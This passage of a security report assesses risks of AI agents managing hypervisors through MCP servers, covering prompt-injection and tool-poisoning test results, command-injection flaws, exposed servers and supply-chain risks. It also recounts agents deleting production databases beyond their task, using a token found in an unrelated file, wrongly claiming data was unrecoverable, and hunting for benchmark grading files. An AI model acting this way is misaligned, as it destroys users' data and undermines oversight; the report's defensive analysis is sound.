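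Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models resisted these attacks much better than older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the attacker's text as prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway.

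The attacks counted as successful had a wide range of outcomes. A separate server recorded a web request from the agent in 35% of them, and the request contained the secret in only 12%. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that returned a placeholder. The overall success rate is therefore better evidence of how often models follow poisoned descriptions than of how often they leak secrets.

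The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none checked descriptions for malicious content. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, mainly because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which incidentally blocks tool shadowing by name.

Better recognition of malicious instructions may not help a model when a tool's description contains none. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning (2026)* tested malicious tools offered by web pages on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models often did better when the attack relied on the wording of the description, and in one condition the average attack success rate fell from 35% to 17%. But they still called the malicious tool 94% to 100% of the time when the attack relied on the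 tool's presence. A comparable case for a hypervisor would be a malicious tool with an ordinary description, such as "Restart a virtual machine".

### Tests with logs, files and terminals

None of the experiments described here used a hypervisor's management interface. Shah's comes closest, because it gave agents logs from Amazon's cloud and tools for administering it. Shah placed 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls in logs, error reports and build output, and told the models to investigate and fix problems. Each of the eight models saw each item five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so nothing was damaged. Five of the models compare as follows:

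| Model | Ran the attacker's exact command | Tried any dangerous command | Tried a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

In the middle column, Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with an attack, so the injected text may not have caused most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's exact command, but it tried other dangerous commands only when an attack was present, which might be enough for an attacker who wanted to cause disruption.

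The most effective attacks looked like routine operations. GPT-4o resisted a crude attempt to override its instructions in all five trials, but followed a log entry that cited a fictitious company procedure in all five. Another model, Devstral 2, justified its action on the grounds that the logs documented the solution. An attacker could disguise instructions in a guest's notes the same way, since real notes often contain procedures.

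Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested command-line agents by hiding 56 kinds of attack in file names, files, settings, terminal output and archives across 40 tasks. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded against 19 models, most of which are no longer their developers' newest. Against GPT-5, 26.3% succeeded, yet the model still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, often treating the injected instruction as a prerequisite. The same happens in the inventory example, where the administrator gets the report and has little reason to suspect an attack.

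The software around the model also made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents that offer structured tools instead of a bare command line, and only 22% worked again. Hypervisor servers also offer structured tools, which may make them harder to attack than agents with a bare command line. But most of their tools already perform administrative actions, so an attacker needs a command line less.

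How the application labels text may matter too. In *LivePI (2026)*, attacks through group-chat messages succeeded against every model tested, while email attacks succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases. The agent software labelled other people's chat messages as coming from the user, but labelled tool outputs as tool results. A guest's notes normally arrive as a tool result, which is the safer label. If an administrator pastes them into the conversation, they arrive as the user's own words.

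### What model training has achieved

Dziemian and colleagues describe the largest test with human attackers, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Each participant could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action to trigger. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools were more vulnerable, at 4.8%, than those that wrote code or controlled a computer screen.

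A tenant writing in a notes field would know less than these participants, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, attackers can develop an attack on one model and then use it on another. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

Newer models have improved further. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in July for a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which also ran the competition. They give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

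| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also reports that OpenAI acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

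A developer reported these results for its own model, and some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks used against that developer's models in the competition, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn that low rates in their own test may partly reflect similar examples in training. An attacker with a new method might succeed more often than the table suggests.

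Repeated attempts also make an attacker more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an older Gray Swan benchmark, in which the attacker's success rate against that model was 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because no attempt works in some scenarios.

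In a data centre, an attacker can repeat an attempt with little effort. A note stays in place until someone removes it, so every inventory report is another attempt, and the tenant can keep changing the wording. Anthropic reports that 0.2% of attempts succeed against Claude Opus 5. That rate is low for a single report but less reassuring for a company whose agent reads the notes of 500 guests every night.

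### What filters and warnings have achieved

Filters that look for injected instructions have done poorly when the instructions are embedded in ordinary operational data. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter detected 1 of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, while Amazon's doesn't inspect tool results. The filters detected the same attacks when they appeared without the surrounding log format, so the timestamps and service names seem to have hidden them.

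Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences against a set of especially effective attacks, which succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence. Two models designed to detect harmful text reduced the success rate only to about 44%. Labelling each piece of outside text with its source reduced it by 32.5 percentage points, and explicit instructions to ignore injected commands reduced it to 14.3%. The instructions made one model noticeably worse at its normal work but improved two others.

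Scanning tool descriptions when a server is first connected helps somewhat more. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of the false alarms came from descriptions that recommended another tool by name, as a careful developer might. The scanner can't catch an attack in a guest's notes, because the notes arrive later, in the result of a tool call.

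The two add-on protections that Yang and colleagues tested stopped, on average, 18% and 29% of the attacks they were meant to cover. Neither could stop attacks on the connection or on flawed client software.

A much simpler measure worked well in Shah's experiment. When the prompt told the models to report their findings and not to fix anything, seven of the eight ran the attacker's command in less than 2% of trials. The eighth, Llama 3.3 70B, still ran it in 30%. This instruction would suit the administrator who wanted an inventory report, but not one who wants the agent to restart a failed guest.

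## What weaknesses lie in the server software and its network exposure?

Even if a model doesn't follow an attacker's instructions, it can still pass the attacker's text to an MCP server that mishandles it. Some servers let part of a tool's parameters run as an operating-system command. Others accept calls from anyone who can reach them over the network. Either weakness can let an attacker use the server's account on the management interface.

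### How a parameter becomes a command

Developers often build a tool on top of an existing command-line program. The quick way is to have the server put the model's parameter into a command line and pass it to a shell, the program that reads command lines and starts other programs. This makes command injection possible, because the shell reads the developer's text and the parameter as one line. A special character in a guest's name can end the developer's command and begin another.

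The tool's schema usually doesn't prevent this, because a parameter of type "string" accepts any characters. The `vmid` parameter in the earlier restart example is safer, because a server that accepts only whole numbers rejects any input containing a second command.

CVE-2025-53355 is a command injection flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes, a community server for managing Kubernetes clusters. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53355* (2025), the server put unchecked parameters into command lines, so an attacker could run commands with the privileges of the server's process. Version 2.5.0 fixed the flaw in July 2025. Its severity score of 7.5 out of 10 reflects an attack that needs no account but is difficult and requires some action by a user. These conditions fit an attack through an agent, in which the attacker plants text that the model passes to the server while handling a user's ordinary request.

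The safer method is to start the program directly and pass each argument separately, as Corgea's *MCP Server Kubernetes vulnerable to command injection in several tools* recommends. No shell interprets the text, so a special character is just part of the name. The developer still has to ensure that the program doesn't treat a name as an option.

A model's resistance to prompt injection gives little protection against this kind of flaw. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything, because the model only has to copy a guest's name into a tool call, which is a normal part of its work.

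The second flaw, CVE-2026-5059, is in aws-mcp-server, a community project that lets agents use Amazon's cloud command-line program. The server has a list of allowed commands, but it doesn't properly check the caller's text before running it, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without logging in. ZeroPath's *Brief Summary* explains that this requires the HTTP transport, under which the server listens on port 8000 by default. With stdio, the flaw remains, but an attacker has to reach it through the AI application.

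The Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme run by the security company Trend, reported the flaw in September 2025. The maintainer rejected the report in December, and the programme published it in April 2026 without a fix, so updating the server would not have protected users. The programme's only advice was to restrict who can interact with the server.

Other servers have had similar flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9654* (2025) describes command injection in mcp-ssh, and CVE-2025-59376 let callers of another Kubernetes server bypass its write restrictions.

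### Why the credential is at risk too

An attacker who can run commands in the server's process can usually read whatever the process can read, including its password or API token. For a hypervisor server, that credential is often more useful to the attacker than the machine the server runs on.

Suppose a server has no deletion tool, but its token includes `VM.Allocate` on all guests. An attacker who steers the agent can't delete a guest through that server, but one who copies the token can delete guests by calling the management interface directly, which also bypasses the AI application's approval prompts. Updating the server removes the flaw but doesn't invalidate the copied token, so the administrator also has to revoke it.

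A narrow role limits what the attacker can do with the token, but the server's route into the management network may still be useful. Rapid7 describes two critical vCenter flaws from 2026, each with a severity score of 9.8, that an attacker with network access to vCenter could exploit without an account. An intruder on the MCP server's machine could have had that access even if the server's account was read-only.

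### Hypervisor servers have no published flaws of this kind

There appears to be no published vulnerability in an MCP server for Proxmox VE, vSphere or libvirt as of October 2026. This is weak evidence that the servers are safe. Security researchers tend to examine widely used software, and most of these servers are small community projects with no published usage figures. A maintainer can also fix a flaw without announcing it, or reject a report, as the maintainer of aws-mcp-server did.

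A server that sends requests to a management API, as Red Hat's does, does not need a shell for that work. But if it puts unchecked text into the path of a request, the text could change which object the request refers to. The safety of servers that start other programs, such as mcqemu and kubectl-mcp-server, depends more on how their developers pass arguments to those programs.

The closest published case concerns Glances, a monitoring program that can watch the guests on a libvirt host. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-46606*, versions before 4.5.5 read the guests' names from libvirt and inserted them into commands without checking them. Anyone who could create or rename a guest could therefore, without involving an AI model, run commands as the account that ran Glances, commonly root on hypervisor hosts.

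Fluid Attacks' *OS Command Injection In glances* adds that another part of the program did clean process names before using them. The Ansible plug-in for Proxmox VE had the same kind of gap. The Glances flaw mattered only where an administrator had turned on guest monitoring. Members of the `libvirt` group gained nothing from it, since libvirt's usual configuration already lets them become root on the host. But a cloud tenant with no power beyond naming their own guest might have gained control of the host.

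### The dispute over starting stdio servers

An AI application starts a stdio server by running a command from its configuration. Anthropic's official toolkits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the toolkit returns an error, but the command has already run. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this design a critical flaw in MCP itself.

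An administrator who types the command on their own laptop can run any program there anyway. The behaviour becomes dangerous when software accepts the command from someone else, and OX Security found several products that did:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows that IBM owns, let visitors add a stdio server without logging in. OX Security found more than 915 publicly accessible copies.
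- Letta, a platform for AI agents, offered only remote servers in its interface. A logged-in user who altered the request could add a stdio server anyway and run commands on Letta's production machines.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent change the file that lists MCP servers. Text from an attacker's website could lead the agent to add an entry, and the editor then ran the command without showing the user the change.

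OX Security estimates that the problem affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* attributes the same numbers to OX Security, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Anthropic replied that the behaviour is expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the company as saying that it isn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX Security, Anthropic also considers the developer responsible for checking any input that reaches the command. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly states that a malicious stdio server can already run any code "by virtue of being run".

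Anthropic's argument is convincing when the person who chooses the command also controls the machine. That person gains no new power, and a toolkit that starts local programs has to run commands. Windsurf was the only editor OX Security examined in which the attack needed no user interaction, which also supports the argument. But the argument doesn't fit LangFlow, where a stranger could supply the command and no user had to approve it.

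OX Security's strongest evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms. It also lists ten affected products, three of which it marks as patched. These findings show that many developers made the same mistake with the official toolkits, which is a good reason to add a warning or a safer default. They don't show that attackers could take over 200,000 servers, and OX doesn't explain in its announcement how it reached that figure. Download counts include repeated and automated installations, and an installation is vulnerable only if an outsider's input can reach its configuration.

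OX Security's proposed remedy would also help less than the company claims. It suggested that developers either choose the allowed commands in advance or set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands are dangerous. Setting the flag makes a developer no safer. A list of allowed commands can also fail. In OX Security's own test, Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters, but one of the allowed programs had an option for running other commands. A reliable list would have to specify the arguments as well as the program.

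The finding matters little for someone who runs mcp-proxmox from a fixed command on their own computer. It matters more for a company whose employees can add MCP servers to a shared web platform. If the platform's machine also runs the hypervisor MCP server, an employee who can add a stdio server may be able to read the hypervisor token.

### Two surveys of servers on the internet

An HTTP server with no flaws in its code is still open to strangers if it doesn't check who is calling. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues surveyed how often this happens. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and sent each an MCP handshake. Of these, 7,973 were live servers. A manual check of 100 found one mistake.

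Among the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The exception was a company's customer database with more than 5,000 records, including names and addresses. The company had intended the service to be internal and left out authentication by mistake. A hypervisor's MCP server could be exposed to the internet in the same way.

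OX Security's estimate of over 7,000 publicly accessible servers is close to the total number of live servers in this survey, so it may describe public MCP servers in general rather than ones with a demonstrated flaw.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common category of flaw, found in 96.6% of them, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new AI application register with a login service automatically. Some services accept any return address during registration, so an attacker can register their own address and send a user a link to the genuine login page. If the user approves the request, the service sends a code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the MCP server as that user.

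These results don't mean that every OAuth server is easy to break into. The attack needs a user to click the link and approve access, and automatic registration is meant to accept unknown applications. The sample also leaves out some better-protected servers, because Zhou and colleagues could test only those that let them register and log in. They excluded 316 servers with strict enterprise access controls. A vCenter server behind a company's own staff login would probably have been excluded for the same reason.

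Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, went further in the August study *Exposed by Design* and called the servers' tools. Padilla gathered addresses from 11 sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet scans, and confirmed 640 servers in four rounds in July. Padilla ran automated security tests on 414 of them, then checked the serious findings by hand and filed 68 vulnerability reports.

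| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Live servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 over four rounds |
| No credential needed | 40.55% | 22.8% in the third round (106 of 464) |
| Used OAuth | 30.45% | 8.2% of the 414 tested |
| Tested for flaws | 119 OAuth servers | 414 servers |
| Flaws confirmed by hand | 325 | 68 |

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require an API key, so this is not the share that anyone could use. The figure is also inflated because Padilla excluded servers that answered the first request with an authentication error, which would have removed many properly configured OAuth servers. Padilla also writes that none of the servers tested required authentication, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 106 among 464.

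Another of Padilla's figures is more relevant to infrastructure risk. The 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running shell commands, which Padilla says callers could use without a credential. A few servers with many tools could account for much of that total. The study identified the tools mainly from their names, descriptions and parameters, and some may run commands only in a disposable test environment.

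The tests also flagged 29 servers for server-side request forgery, in which a caller gets the server to send a web request to an address the caller can't reach. On a server inside a data centre, this flaw could help an outsider find or contact a private management interface. In one published case, Padilla pointed a document server at the internal address where Amazon's cloud supplies credentials, and the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it could also have been a timeout, so it doesn't prove that an attacker could have obtained the credentials.

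Neither survey gives a figure for hypervisor servers. Zhou and colleagues group their 7,973 servers by type of authentication, and Padilla doesn't sort servers by what they manage. Both miss servers that an administrator runs over stdio or on a private network, and most hypervisor servers probably run that way. Padilla had not yet published the details of 49 of the 68 reports, so one of those 49 could concern a hypervisor server.

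The number of exposed servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. A company that searches for its own exposed servers once a year could easily miss one that an employee put online for a week.

### Stored secrets, unchecked certificates and open endpoints

A local server commonly gets its token from a configuration file or from environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts), where the token is usually in plain text. Other programs running under the same user account can normally read the file, and often the environment variables of a running process too. A backup or file-synchronization program may also copy the file to another computer. Padilla points out that local MCP servers run as the user and have access to the user's files. A calendar server on an administrator's laptop may therefore be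 able to read the Proxmox VE token used by the hypervisor server.

The token is better kept in the operating system's password store than in the configuration file, because a copy of the file then doesn't contain it. The server still has to load the token into memory to use it, so an attacker who runs code in the server can probably get it.

Servers can also leak secrets in their replies. Padilla's tests flagged 18 servers for exposing tokens or similar data, for example in error messages. When an agent receives such an error, the secret becomes part of the conversation. The AI application may then send it to the model's provider and save it in the chat history.

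By default, mcp-proxmox doesn't check the management interface's certificate, so it can't confirm that it has reached the right machine. This is probably for convenience, because a new Proxmox VE installation uses a certificate that other computers don't recognise, and the check would make the first connection fail.

With the check off, an attacker who can redirect the traffic can pose as the Proxmox VE host with their own certificate. mcp-proxmox would accept the certificate and send its API token, which it includes in every request. The attacker could forward the request to the real host, and the agent would get its normal answer. Someone who only listens to the network can't read the token, because the traffic is still encrypted.

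The attacker must get between the two machines on the network, which is hard on a well-separated management network and easier on a home or office network. The administrator can prevent this attack by making the computer that runs mcp-proxmox trust the host's certificate and then turning on certificate verification.

ISH2YU's VMware MCP server has an HTTP endpoint without authentication. Anyone who can reach the endpoint can call the server's tools without the vCenter password, because the server carries out the calls with its own vCenter account.

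An administrator can make such an endpoint accept connections only from the same computer, or put it behind a gateway that requires a login. The first option still leaves the server open to DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's web page points its own domain name at the visitor's computer. The browser then treats the local server as part of the attacker's site and may let the page send it requests. Model Context Protocol recommends that developers of local servers use stdio to avoid this, or require a token if they use HTTP.

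### Installing a malicious or altered package

Whoever controls an MCP server's package controls what the server does with its credential. A malicious hypervisor MCP server could run its advertised tools correctly while also sending the token to its author. Neither reading the tool descriptions nor reviewing each tool call would reveal this, because the extra code can run without the model.

A package's name doesn't reliably show who made it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) lists the vulnerable community server for Amazon's cloud under the name `aws-mcp`, which a user could easily mistake for an Amazon product. Amazon's own MCP servers don't have the flaw, according to ZeroPath. An attacker can deliberately choose a misleading name, or one that differs from a popular package's name by a single letter.

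MCP registries don't reliably catch such packages. OX Security submitted a harmless test entry that stood in for a malicious server, and 9 of 11 registries accepted it. The test didn't measure how many people would install such a server. OX Security recommends installing only from verified sources, such as GitHub's official MCP registry. That makes impersonation harder, but it doesn't help if an attacker takes over a genuine maintainer's account.

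A package can also change after the user has checked it. People commonly start local servers with `npx` or `uvx`, which can download and run a package in one step. Unless the user specifies a version, a new installation may fetch whatever the maintainer published last. Specifying a version prevents unexpected changes, and comparing the file's cryptographic hash with a known value detects an altered copy, but the user then has to install security fixes, such as version 2.5.0 of mcp-server-kubernetes, deliberately. The packages that the server depends on can be altered in the same way.

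The source code of libvirt-mcp is private and mcqemu has no provenance record, so users have less to examine before trusting either one with a credential. This doesn't suggest that either is malicious.

A server that has nothing to do with virtual machines can also put a hypervisor at risk. JFrog found a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote MCP servers. The flaw allowed a malicious server to run commands on a user's computer when the user connected to it through mcp-remote. An attacker could have stolen a hypervisor token from an administrator who tried out an untrusted server this way on the machine where the token was stored.

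Model Context Protocol requires AI applications that offer one-click installation to show the exact start command and get the user's approval. This lets users reject a suspicious command, but a malicious package can have an ordinary one. The guidance also recommends running servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. A sandbox can keep a malicious hypervisor server away from the administrator's other files, and strict network rules can stop it from sending the token elsewhere. Neither measure prevents the server from misusing the token on the hypervisor, because the server needs both the token and the connection to work.

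## What damage have agents with administrative access done by mistake?

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by misunderstanding a request or the system it is working on. In four of the best-documented incidents, which happened between July 2025 and April 2026, a coding agent deleted a live database or disrupted a cloud service. None of the four involved a hypervisor, and none of the published accounts describes the agent acting through an MCP server.

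### Four incidents

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted live data from the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application there. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. He hadn't given the agent a credential; it used the platform's own access to the database. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

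The cause of a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is disputed. Reuters cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers used was then interrupted for 13 hours. Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

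Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls and "not AI". It says the event affected only its tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and it denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper reports any lost data. Their explanations are compatible, since the misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did, which Amazon's reply doesn't address.

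Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, lost his course platform on 26 February 2026 while moving a different website to AWS. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata, that he let Claude Code run Terraform on his AWS account. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and his was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

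Grigorev then gave the agent an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the archived one, which described the live course platform. It then used Terraform to destroy the resources listed in that file, which deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic snapshots disappeared too. AWS support found one that Grigorev couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He blames himself for letting the agent run such commands, and says it had advised him to keep the two projects separate.

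PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an API token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. One API call deleted the database and its backups.

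The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their reservations. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the lost data, as Crane confirmed (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both accept that the token in this case allowed far more than its purpose required. Railway's API used to delete volumes immediately, while its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. The API now allows 48 hours too.

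In two of these cases, the agent wrote a confession. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and Tom's Hardware quotes the Replit agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". Such confessions are weak evidence of what caused the action, because a model produces them afterwards in answer to a question. The Replit agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data.

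### What carries over to hypervisors

The PocketOS case is the most relevant to hypervisors. An agent with a command line on an administrator's laptop could find the hypervisor token in an MCP server's configuration file and use it directly, as a thief could.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which leaves no token on the user's disk. With that server, the token this agent used would not have been there. He also argues that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that claim is too strong. If one of the tools deletes guests, an agent can still use it on the wrong guest.

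Grigorev's case applies less well to hypervisor tools, because a single Terraform command can destroy everything listed in a state file. With most of these tools, an agent would need many calls to do similar damage, and someone might notice in time to stop it. But administrators who manage Proxmox VE through its Terraform plug-in have the same exposure as Grigorev.

Recovery could be much harder on a hypervisor. In the two worst incidents, AWS and Railway restored the data from copies that their customers couldn't see. A company that runs its own hypervisors has no provider holding such copies, so its loss may be permanent unless it keeps a backup that the agent's account can't delete.

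### Four kinds of error

The incidents involve four kinds of error, and a single incident can combine several of them:

| Kind of error | Where it occurred | What it could look like on a hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: the agent acts on a different object from the one the user meant | Grigorev's course platform | The agent deletes a guest that has taken over an old guest's number |
| Wrong environment: the agent changes production when the work belongs in a test system | PocketOS, Replit | The agent stops VM 101 on the production cluster, not the test cluster |
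| Destructive repair: the agent deletes whatever is in its way | PocketOS, and Kiro by the Financial Times's account | The agent replaces a guest that won't start with a new one from a template, and loses its data |
| Action beyond the task: the agent does something nobody asked for | Replit, PocketOS | The agent is asked why storage is full and deletes old snapshots |

Proxmox VE makes it easy to act on the wrong target because it reuses guest numbers. Suppose an administrator tells an agent on Monday to delete VM 105, an old test server, at the end of the week. On Tuesday, a colleague deletes it by hand and creates a payroll server, for which Proxmox VE suggests the lowest free number, 105. On Friday, the agent stops and deletes VM 105, which is now the payroll server. The number matches the administrator's instruction, so checking the number alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. The agent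 could do this if it had a role on `/vms`, but not if it had access only to the old VM 105, because Proxmox VE removes a guest's own access rules when it deletes the guest.

Identifying a VM by name isn't much safer than identifying it by number. Proxmox VE lets two guests have the same name. Even when the names differ, as with `web-1` and `web-01`, "restart the web server" could mean either. Numbers are unique only within a cluster, so a company with separate test and production clusters may well have a VM 101 on both. Which one the agent restarts then depends on which MCP server it calls.

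Newer models can still go beyond their assigned task. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

### How reliably agents do infrastructure work

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to virtual machine administration. It tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on 12 tasks, such as repairing a storage cluster or recovering a database, with three attempts at each. Seven of the tasks ran on clusters of virtual machines under libvirt. The agents had root inside the machines and didn't use libvirt's management interface, so the results are better evidence about work inside guests than about creating or deleting guests.

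The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly, and the weakest completed 33.3%. Across all combinations, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last (through a restart, for example), but only 38.9% of the checks on whether the agent had cleaned up. The last figure is rough because only two tasks had cleanup checks.

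Gao and colleagues also used a model to look for dangerous commands in the logs. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, or 0.16%. Most were attempts to find the benchmark's grading files, which undermine the test but don't damage the infrastructure. Three deleted data, including live copies of a database, and two switched off a security protection more broadly than necessary. The true rate is probably higher, because the logs were incomplete and the model may have missed some dangerous commands.

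Commands that look harmless can also do damage. In one task, the agent had to recover a database from its log of recent changes, but opening the database could destroy the part of the log the agent needed. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once. Asking an agent only to diagnose a broken guest carries a similar risk.

Agents scored lower on two tests with live applications on Kubernetes. In one, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), the best configuration had a 64.3% pass rate across 20 incidents. Failures included incomplete repairs and changes that made the system less safe.

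*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 19 MCP tools and about sixty overlapping faults per run. For each fault, agents earned a third of the credit for connecting it with the right alerts, a third for finding the cause, and a third for repairing it. Attempting a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, halved the score for the whole run. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100.

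This score is low partly because each fault lasted four to twelve minutes and the agent could act only in sessions of less than two minutes. Agents often found the causes but almost never finished a repair before the fault ended. Tian and colleagues note that the best agents fixed up to 78.5% of problems on an easier benchmark with one fault at a time. An agent that does well on a single broken guest may therefore do much worse when a whole host fails and dozens of alerts arrive together.

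### What agents do with a vague request

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents act on something they should have left alone, which those success rates don't show. The study used 69 operations tasks, such as restarting a service or deleting old files, with 32 versions of the request for each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The system stayed the same across versions, and a program compared its state before and after each run.

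Five combinations of agent and model took the test with approval prompts switched off. When they acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. How exactly the request identified the target made the largest difference:

| Outcome when the agent acted | Exact target | Most ambiguous target |
|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
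| Acted on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Exceeded the necessary scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

(The last two outcomes can occur in the same run.)

The agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would reach a shared or production system, acting in 64.0% of those runs compared with 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained. They exceeded the scope most often on tasks involving shared infrastructure, such as capacity limits and alerts, where one setting affects many services. A hypervisor's storage and network settings are shared in the same way.

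Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification in 38% to 45% of all runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. DeepSeek-v4 completed the most tasks safely but also acted on the wrong target most often, because it nearly always took some action.

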